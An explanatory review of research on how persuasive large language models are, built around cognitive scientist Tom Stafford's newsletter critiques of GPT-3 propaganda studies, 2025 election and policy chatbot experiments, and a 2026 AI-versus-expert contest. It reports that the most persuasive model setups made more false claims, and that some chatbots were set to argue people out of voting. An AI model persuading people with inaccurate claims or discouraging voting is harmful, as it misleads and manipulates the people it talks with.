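# Tom Stafford on how persuasive large language models are

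## How Stafford thinks persuasion works, and his 2024 review of AI propaganda

Tom Stafford is Professor of Cognitive Science at the University of Sheffield. Between 2024 and 2026 he reviewed the main experiments on whether large language models (LLMs) change people's minds. LLMs, the technology behind chatbots, are AI systems that are trained on text and can write and hold a conversation. Researchers and officials had begun to worry that they would give propagandists an endless supply of convincing text. Stafford accepts that LLMs persuade people. He thinks they do it mostly with facts and arguments, and he takes this as good news about human reason.

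The reviews appear in his newsletter, *Reasonable People*. Its premise, as Stafford put it in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), is that "people are more reasonable than often portrayed", though he adds that propaganda, false beliefs and foolishness are real. He held this view before people were asking about chatbots. In *For argument's sake*, a short ebook that he lists among his *Books and projects*, he revisits classic persuasion experiments and argues that reason alone can be a powerful force. He is also Sheffield's Research Practice Lead, a post he describes as encouraging practices that support robust and trusted research. His reviews reflect that job, as he usually checks a team's methods before turning to its claims.

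### His own experiment on changing minds

In May 2021, Brand and Stafford ran a persuasion experiment with 716 British adults, reported in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (2022). Of the participants, 479 had said they were against the vaccines and 237 were neutral. Everyone first read a statement of who the researchers were and why they had no stake in selling vaccines. Each participant then read four question-and-answer dialogues of 200 to 500 words, on matters such as whether the vaccines were safe or rushed. Half chose their dialogues from a set of 20, and the rest got a random selection.

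Brand and Stafford's study did not use a language model, although *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) lists it among studies of LLMs. Its dialogues were all prepared in advance, and participants could not type their own questions. The material came from an earlier French experiment with a simple menu-driven chatbot, in which the share of people refusing vaccination fell from 36% to 29%. Brand and Stafford wanted to know whether the chatbot had worked because people could pick the questions that bothered them.

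Apparently it had not. The share who said they would refuse a vaccine fell from 53% to 44%, and choosing the questions made no difference. Most of the movement was modest: 62 people went from "no" to "undecided", 25 from "undecided" to "yes", and only six all the way from "no" to "yes". People who spent more than the median four minutes reading improved their attitudes more, though their intentions moved no further than other people's. Brand and Stafford suggest that what counts is enough relevant information from a source that explains itself. Their design cannot quite establish this, because both groups read persuasive material. With no group that read nothing, the nine-point fall is a change over time, and some of it may have other causes. (They did check one of these, the tendency of extreme answers to drift back towards the middle on a second asking, and found that the firmest opponents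 had moved least, the reverse of what such drift would produce.)

### Why people resist, and when they give way

The psychology that Stafford relies on comes largely from the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and his collaborator Dan Sperber. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. The argument is evolutionary. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would do better to stop listening. Humans depend on what others tell them far more than other apes do, so they must have some way of sorting good messages from bad. On Mercier's account, people check a claim against what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and means them well.

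These checks let information in as well as keep it out. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Mercier describes experiments with small logic problems that most people get wrong while feeling sure they are right. They change their minds quite easily when shown a good argument for the correct answer. Stafford (2026) uses a famous problem of this sort, the Wason selection task, in his lecture slides. Four cards show E, H, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The cards to turn are E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule but nothing behind the 4 could. The answer is hard to find but easy to accept once somebody explains it. Mercier and Sperber's broader theory, which the slides label "interactionist", is that reasoning evolved for this kind of exchange, in which people argue lopsidedly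 for their own side, examine the other side's case more strictly, and often get further together than they would alone.

The theory predicts that people will ignore most attempts to persuade them, especially anonymous messages they cannot question, but will change their minds when someone gives them evidence they can assess. Mercier thinks people today more often err by rejecting true claims than by accepting false ones. He points out that vaccine refusers have heard accurate information about vaccines and rejected it.

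Not all psychologists and philosophers see belief this way. *Belief*, a philosophy paper subtitled "Dumb, Cold, & Cynical", defends a "Spinozan" model, on which people automatically believe a claim when they take it in and need effort to reject it afterwards. Part of the evidence is that distracted people go on to reason from claims they had no chance to examine. If that is right, distracted readers are easy to persuade. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) objects that humans did not evolve amid constant messages from competing strangers, so the failures of modern mass persuasion are weak evidence about how our defences evolved. The reviewer still allows that those failures are evidence against simple gullibility, which is what matters for propaganda.

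### What propaganda does if it does not persuade

Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviews evidence from psychology and social science and rejects the old view that humans are "strongly gullible". He argues that historians and the public have wrongly credited even propaganda, the obvious counterexample, with changing people's beliefs. In Stafford's summary, propaganda encourages people to express what they already believe, helps them coordinate around those beliefs, and lets a government signal which opinions are acceptable. Mercier argues that, apart from these effects, there is no good evidence that propaganda ever persuades anyone.

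Such influence can change a population's behaviour a great deal while changing few private opinions. Somebody who hears a hostile view on the radio every day learns that it is safe to voice, and that neighbours have learned the same. In *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency*, Hyska (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. She argues that some propaganda is evidence of the speaker's power and of how risky opposition would be, and that taking this evidence seriously is not irrational. In her view, the damage is to people's ability to act as a group. Stafford titled a later issue of the newsletter, on Mercier's claim, *Propaganda is dangerous, but not because it is persuasive*.

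The cautious version of the claim, that propaganda rarely produces large shifts in public opinion, is well supported. It is easy to confuse with the bolder version, that propaganda persuades nobody at all, which a single well-run experiment could undermine.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

In a persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive a persuasive message or to join a control group, which gets no persuasion or has a chat on an unrelated subject. Everyone then reports how far they agree with a statement, and researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the message group's average minus the control group's, in percentage points. It is based on what people report about themselves, and a five-point effect may mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people shifted a lot.

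The first experiment Stafford reviewed, from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), largely followed this pattern. The researchers took six articles of 151 to 308 words that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, plus three propaganda pieces on other subjects to imitate. GPT-3 wrote three new articles per topic, 18 in all. In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each respondent rated the main claims of four topics without reading about them, as a control, then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims. One claim was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Another was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico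 border.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Agreed or strongly agreed | Points above control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% | – |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that never made the main claim | 45.6% | 21.2 |
| GPT-3 articles from a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% | 22.0 |
| Edited prompt, best-scoring of three articles per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 |

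These figures are the shares of people who agreed, and the gaps between them look larger than the same effects would on the 0–100 scale. On that scale, a move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" is 25 points. If 19.1% of respondents had made that move and nobody else had changed their answer, the average would have risen by less than five points. Goldstein and colleagues also calculated averages and found the same overall pattern, but the "19 points" here is directly comparable only with figures from later experiments that use the same measure.

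The experiment is now dated. OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 before the paper came out, and the models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4. Goldstein and colleagues called for tests of newer models in a September 2024 policy brief. Later experiments also let the model hold a conversation, whereas this one used articles.

### Stafford's objections

Stafford published his review within weeks, calling it a "bullet review" after the fastest form of chess. He praised the team for preregistering its analysis (filing the plan in public before seeing the results), recording every departure from that plan, and sharing its articles, data and code. He was 90% sure that he would get the same numbers if he repeated the work, but he doubted whether they measured persuasion.

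Stafford rejects the 52.7% figure because testing several articles and then dropping the weaker ones has to raise the average of the rest. Even if three articles on a topic were equally good, their scores would differ by chance, and the highest would be, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. The original propaganda had only one article per topic, so it didn't have this advantage. Stafford concludes that the comparison means nothing, which is a little too strong. Some of GPT-3's articles really were worse than others. One on Syrian oil and two on the border wall did significantly worse than the originals, so a propagandist would gain something by removing the weak articles. We can't tell how much from these data, because the study used the same answers to choose the best articles and to score them. Using half the respondents to choose the articles and the other half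 to score them would have solved the problem. The objection doesn't affect the other rows of the table, including the 45.6% figure, for which a human reader discarded two articles because of their content, not their scores.

Stafford also questions how committed the respondents were to their answers. They came from Lucid, a company that supplies survey participants, and they clicked through some screens and marked a five-point scale. The team had removed people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, but a person can pay attention and still not care. Stafford asks whether they would bet money on their answers or change their vote. The same question applies to every experiment with online volunteers, including his own vaccine study.

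Another objection is that respondents may have agreed with a claim simply because they had just read it. The survey gave them an article making the claim, then asked whether it was true. Somebody with no settled view might reasonably agree that it might be. Any survey that asks for opinions straight after a message runs this risk, but it was acute here because the control data came from people who had read nothing, and because the question restated the article's main claim. A comparison group that saw only the claim would have separated the effect of the writing from the effect of being told.

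The published averages give slight support to Stafford's view. Dropping the two of 18 GPT-3 articles that never stated the thesis raised average agreement by 2.1 points, which means agreement was about 19 points lower for those two than for the other GPT-3 articles on their topics. That gap is roughly the size of the whole GPT-3 effect, so the two articles seem to have done almost nothing to raise agreement. Two articles are very few, and an article that does not argue for a claim should not persuade anyone of it anyway. Still, the figures fit readers repeating what the page asserted at least as well as they fit readers being persuaded by its argument. Oddly, only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, fewer than agreed with its theses.

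The comparison between GPT-3's articles and the originals holds up fairly well against this objection. Both groups of readers faced the same pressure to agree, so the small gap between them is a fair comparison of the two writers, at least by this measure. But it is still unclear whether either writer changed anyone's beliefs.

Stafford's most serious criticism is that the survey didn't test the effects people fear from propaganda. Those effects last, and they lead people to drop old convictions or do something costly, such as supporting a war or invading a government building. The survey measured agreement minutes after reading, on topics about which few Americans can have had strong convictions. A follow-up survey can test whether effects last, and later researchers have run them. It would have been awkward here because the team, for good ethical reasons, told respondents at the end that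 they had been reading propaganda. Costly action is harder to test in any survey experiment. Wardle and colleagues make the same criticism of research on LLM persuasion as a whole, which mostly treats persuasion as a short-term change in survey answers.

Stafford ends by saying that the study "isn't evidence that such propaganda is persuasive", which overstates his case. The study is weak evidence that a short anonymous article can shift what people say about unfamiliar matters, and this counts against the claim that propaganda persuades nobody. It counts little against the cautious version of Mercier's thesis, because respondents had little prior belief to check the articles against and did not know who had written them, so the mechanisms Mercier describes had little chance to operate.

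Similar objections apply to Stafford's own study with Brand. They used an online panel, asked their questions immediately and had no untreated group, yet they concluded that the attitudes of vaccine-hesitant people "are modifiable". Stafford more readily believes that people have changed their minds when the message is accurate and its authors are named. His theory gives him a reason for that, but the two surveys do not, because they record agreement in the same way whether good evidence or a fabricated report produced it.

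Goldstein and his co-authors thought their estimates might be a lower bound on how well LLMs could do relative to human propagandists, since models were improving and a real campaign would reach people more than once. But in remarks reproduced in ISPR's *Study* (2024), Goldstein warned against assuming that a campaign works because it uses AI, and Stafford agrees.

Stafford also doubted that the effort of writing had ever held propaganda back. *Generative propaganda* (2025) later provided evidence on this by comparing articles that DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website, published before and after it adopted AI tools. With the tools, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them no less credible or persuasive than the old ones, as Dolan (2025) reported in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. The tools did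 save effort, but that doesn't show whether the extra articles won over more readers. In 2024, Stafford bet that the harm would come less from persuasive text than from false identities and communities.

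## The 2025 studies of voters and policy opinions

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published a set of experiments in which people held written conversations about politics with a language model, whereas the people who read GPT-3's articles in 2021 could not reply to them. Stafford reviewed both soon afterwards in *Language models are persuasive*. He accepted that the models had changed people's minds, and in the rest of the title he called this "a good thing".

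### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 Americans first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. Each person talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or for Trump. The chatbot had the person's answers, could search the web, and was instructed to be respectful and fact-based. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, people rated the candidates again.

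*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University article, reports how far chatbots shifted voters who initially opposed the candidate being promoted. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

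The candidate experiments had no control group. The main figure that Lin and colleagues report is the gap between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the rival's. Each chatbot pulled in its own direction, so the gap is roughly double what either achieved alone. In Canada, one group moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney and the other 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre, which left them about 10 points apart. (Waldron's 10 points is a different quantity, the shift among people who started out against the candidate.)

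| Election | Participants | Gap between the two chatbots' groups | Gap when the chatbots had to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Stafford objected that the GPT-3 survey did not test strong convictions. That objection hardly applies to a choice between Trump and Harris, and people's preferences still shifted, though only slightly. Opinions shifted much more in an experiment on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. A chatbot arguing for legalisation raised support among strong opponents by about 15 points compared with a control group that chatted about cats and dogs. This result comes from only 99 people, and the true effect could plausibly be from 6 to 24 points.

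The American chatbots also tried to talk the other side's supporters out of voting, for example by arguing that one vote makes no difference. This had no detectable effect on how likely those people said they were to vote. People who shifted their views of the candidates somewhat apparently did not accept everything the chatbots argued.

### What the chatbots did to persuade

Lin and colleagues had two language models score each conversation for 27 persuasion strategies. The chatbots relied most on politeness and on evidence and facts. Stafford points out that this is not very surprising, since their instructions asked for a respectful, argument-based case. One version of the Polish experiment partly addresses his concern by dropping the instructions about style. The chatbots still used much the same strategies, though they told fewer stories, and they were about as persuasive.

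The versions without facts are stronger evidence because the team changed what the chatbots could say. The persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot for the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki even moved his own supporters about three points towards his opponent. But the instructions for these versions banned reasoning and counterevidence as well as facts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of facts from the effect of arguments. A chatbot that has to stay general will also answer questions badly, which may itself put people off.

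Other comparisons are consistent with Stafford's view. In the US, the gap between the two groups was about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and about 1.9 points for conversations about the candidates' personal qualities. In Poland, telling the chatbot not to tailor its case to the individual made no significant difference.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

In the *Science* paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes one model more persuasive than another. They tested 19 models on 707 British political issues between December 2024 and May 2025, collecting 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue, talked to a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statements again. They could leave after two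 turns without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

These experiments had a control group, and the effects are differences between the treatment and control groups on the 0–100 scale. Stafford originally described them as changes in each person's answers from before to after. A reader, Jan Zilinsky, questioned this, and on 12 December 2025 Stafford added a correction with an explanation from Ben Tappin, one of the researchers. The team compares the two groups' answers after the conversation and uses the earlier answers only to make the estimate more precise. The distinction matters because a simple before-and-after change, like the one in Stafford's own vaccine study, may have other causes.

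Across all the conditions, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on average. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
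| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Post-training, which is any training a model gets after its initial training on text, affected persuasiveness more than model size did. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in OpenAI's undisclosed post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was bigger than the 3.2-point gain the team predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

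The team's own method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This made a small open version of Meta's Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain.

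Personalising messages did little to make them more persuasive, even when the model was given a person's age, party, ideology and reasons for their view. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had also found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader. Stafford counts personalisation among the tricks that matter less than people fear.

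### Facts against psychological techniques

In every conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic one simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. The others were:

- **Information:** present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the listener's own moral values.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the listener's views at length before arguing.
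- **Norms:** show that other people, especially similar ones, agree.
- **Storytelling:** use personal experiences and narrative.
- **Debate:** use the rhetorical methods of British parliamentary debates.
- **Mega:** choose freely among all of these.

The information prompt had the largest effect, 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next best prompt's effect was 1.4 points larger than the basic prompt's. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than giving the model no strategy.

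The team then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, whether true or false. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion.

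The evidence that the information prompt works is very good, because the team assigned prompts at random. There is weaker evidence that it works by increasing the number of claims. The team did not randomly assign the number of claims, and a prompt that adds facts may also make a model sound more confident or stick closer to the subject. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but with so few prompts the plausible range runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The study is also not a fair comparison of facts and psychology, because campaigners developed deep canvassing for human volunteers who listen and talk about their own lives, and a chatbot has no personal experiences to share. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that they have not shown these techniques to be weak when people use them.

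### Why Stafford calls this good news

Stafford takes the two papers as evidence that "there are not Words of Power which unlock the unsuspecting citizen's mind". He argues that language models persuade in the same way as anyone else, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that this is more persuasive than the whole collection of tricks from psychology. He thinks the scale is new. Conversation was already the most persuasive method people had, but until now each conversation needed a human to do the persuading.

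The results support Stafford's claims about what the models did more than his claims about how listeners reasoned. People changed their views more when the models made more claims. We would expect this if people weigh evidence, but also if they check nothing and are impressed by somebody who has 25 facts to hand. Participants also changed their views more after conversations they found more informative, but people can feel informed by claims they never examined. Stafford's optimism about human reason depends on people responding more to good evidence than to bad, which neither paper tested.

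The set-up also gave people a reason to be less wary. The American instructions that Lin and colleagues published described the AI as "neutral and non-judgemental", and participants learned in the debriefing that its task had been to persuade them. The researchers had therefore given people an inaccurate assurance about the speaker's intentions, one of the things that Mercier thinks listeners check. The instructions conflict with Nature Asia's press release on the election experiments, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

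Stafford also concludes that if the models disrupt human persuasion, it will not be through "superhuman" ability. Hackenburg and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same mechanism. If information is what persuades, a model that can produce it almost instantly might beat even the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later tested this prediction.

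### Conversation against a fixed text, and the effect a month later

Stafford calls the models persuasive but adds that they "weren't even that persuasive". One reason he gives is that they did not unambiguously outperform a static message, a fixed text that people read without any conversation. The *Science* paper contradicts this. Reading 200 words by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking to it instead moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The candidate experiments in *Nature* did not include a static message for comparison.

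Stafford may have had other research in mind, such as Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample. His remark also seems to conflict with his statement a few lines earlier in the same post that "Dialogue is more persuasive than broadcast". The data support the earlier statement, but a nine-minute conversation contains far more material than a 200-word text, so some of its advantage may come from the extra facts rather than the chance to reply. Testing a static text with as many claims as the conversation would have shown how much.

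Stafford's claim that the effects might not last is better supported, because most of the effect faded. On British policy issues, a single conversation with GPT-4o still had a measurable effect a month later, at 36% to 42% of its original size. For an immediate effect of nine points, that is a little over three points. Lin and colleagues resurveyed their American participants after more than a month and estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained. When they compared the two groups directly, however, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

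Stafford also doubts that the changes would strongly affect what people do, and neither paper settles the question. Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote and found that their answers shifted in line with their preferences, but did not observe any actual votes. Both teams add that people outside a study may not choose to have a long political conversation with a chatbot.

### More persuasive models made more false claims

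Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check all 466,769 claims from their conversations, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% under the information prompt. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

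The team also looked at the 500 conversations it predicted would be the most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and training used. These conversations moved people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

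Hackenburg and colleagues think the falsehoods were more likely a side effect than the cause of the persuasion, and they offer two pieces of evidence. They told one version of Llama to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than the version told to use facts. And among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive. Waldron reports that Rand, a senior researcher on both papers, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts to invent them.

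The experiment with made-up information is a weak test. The instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra falsehood in every four conversations of ten claims each. An effect that small would be nearly impossible to detect. The comparison across conditions is better evidence, though it rests on correlations. The election experiments point the same way. In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, by a wide margin in the US, yet the pro-Trump chatbot moved its opponents less than the pro-Harris one did. (The candidates differed in many other ways, of course.)

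Stafford says the side-effect account sounds "a lot like the formal definition of bullshit". That definition comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the liar, who cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care either way. The comparison suits the reward model well, since it scored replies only on how far they would shift opinion, not on whether they were true. It suits the information prompt less well, because the models were told to give high-quality facts but still supplied more false ones.

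Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that behave like this, but there is little sign that participants in these experiments noticed. False claims did not make the models more persuasive, but neither paper shows that they made the models less persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the AIs as "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". This complicates the idea that persuasion by facts is good news, because people were moved by information that *looked* factual, and they had about nine minutes and no particular reason to check it.

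## The 2026 contest between AI and expert human persuaders

The 2025 experiments compared chatbots with control groups and written messages, but not with human persuaders. Studies that did include human persuaders had mostly found small differences. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which language models were about as persuasive as people on average, though results varied widely. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports a similar result for formal debates, where Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of its contests with 20 experienced debaters. In Schoenegger and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already better than paid crowd workers at persuading people to choose a quiz answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

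Crowd workers are not especially hard to out-persuade. In June 2026 a team from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and two other universities published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which they revised in November. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the *Science* study, also led this one.

### Who competed, and for what

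The team ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three largely repeated the set-up of the *Science* study, with ten positions on British policy. This time, either a human or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, argued for the position, and nobody told participants which they had. The team told all the models to provide plenty of information, the instruction that had worked best in 2025. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

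The human persuaders were well prepared. To find talented amateurs, the team held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research, and voted on which issues everybody would argue. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

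| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Effect, in points above control | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
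| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's effect was a little under 13 points, and it led on all ten issues. Of the people who started out against a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. The canvassers did slightly worse than the best amateurs, perhaps because canvassing is mostly done by speaking and this contest was typed.

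The team also looked for individual humans who could match AI and found none. The best score, from a debater who had received extra coaching, was an estimated 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the random laypeople held only about eight conversations each. That is far too few to measure one person's skill, so the statistical model moves everyone's estimate towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's. But if every human were exactly as good as AI, chance would produce about 16, so the conclusion probably holds.

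### Real money for Save the Children

One of Stafford's objections to the GPT-3 survey was that people's answers had no consequences for them. The fourth experiment addressed this on a small scale. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude's instructions were to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

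Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased giving by 6.6 percentage points of the £1 bonus, or about 7p per person, and AI increased it by 21.3 points, or about 21p. AI persuaded more people to give something (by 6.0 points), and its donors also gave more on average (by 12.9 points).

The team describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is uncertain. The control group had only 341 people, and the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 points. If AI's lead stayed at 14.7 points, AI would be about 11 times as effective at the bottom of that range and just over twice as effective at the top. The lead is much better established, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 points.

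This experiment less clearly supports Stafford's view that facts matter more than psychological techniques. Participants rated their partners on seven methods of persuasion, and AI scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. The biggest gaps were for helping people plan how they would act (15.0 points) and for building up from small commitments to larger ones (12.6 points). Facts about what donations achieve came third, at 10.3 points. The team warns that people who felt convinced may have given AI high marks for everything, so the ratings don't show which methods it used.

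Facts don't always increase donations, either. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a donation decision with a chatbot, another person, or nobody. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers, and people found them more convincing, but donations did not differ. Those chatbots were giving advice, whereas Claude was trying to raise money. Facts may increase donations mainly when the persuader selects them for that purpose.

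### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

An elite debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The team suspected that the AI won because it produced more text in a given time. The team tried to close the gap by improving the humans and, separately, by restricting the AI.

43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

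After coaching, they still trailed the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points, down from 6.0. About half of that improvement seems to be due to the AI performing slightly worse the second time. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average over three experiments.)

Restricting the AI made a much bigger difference. The models waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models are poor at keeping to a word count, so the team adjusted the target every day to make up for earlier replies that were too long or too short. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving it almost exactly tied with the coached debaters.

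The experiment can't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the team restricted both together. The chat system also slowed the humans down. To keep out AI-written text, the team disabled pasting and stopped persuaders from typing until the other person had replied. The coached debaters had already done about 16 hours of paid research, but had to retype every fact. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers might close part of the gap.

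### More claims, true or false

At full speed, AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Judging from their figures, the debaters made about three before coaching and between four and five afterwards.

This number, the claim density, accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasive effect across 13 combinations of persuader and experiment. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Claim density also predicted persuasion better than word count did, and once the team controlled for it, they found no clear difference between humans and AI.

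The team checked some other possible explanations for AI's lead. Schoenegger and colleagues had suggested that AI might win by expressing more conviction. In the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for such words did not reduce its lead. The humans' choice of approach did not explain the gap either. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This supports Stafford's case, because the 2025 experiments had tested such techniques only when chatbots used them.

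Still, claim density only partly explains persuasiveness. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, over longer conversations, but was only as persuasive as they were. Each claim the debaters made was probably more persuasive than each of the AI's.

### Stafford's argument that facts set a limit

Stafford reviewed the study on 22 June 2026 in a post titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans. Panic?* Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes him as seeing no "sinister magic" in the result, because AI is more persuasive when it produces more facts. He adds that the need for evidence limits what anyone can be persuaded of, and that persuasion must "ultimately ground out on what can reasonably be claimed about reality".

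Stafford had given a fuller version of this argument in December 2025. He wrote that all persuaders, from demagogues to language models, have to "work with the grain of reality". People talk to each other, journalists and fact-checkers look into claims, and events prove some claims wrong. A persuader may convince people against the facts for a while, but Stafford expects the advantage to go to whoever's case best fits the truth.

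The models lost their entire lead over expert human persuaders when writing short, slow messages. This is good evidence for Stafford's account of how AI persuades, because we would expect the models to keep part of their lead if they had some special power over people's minds.

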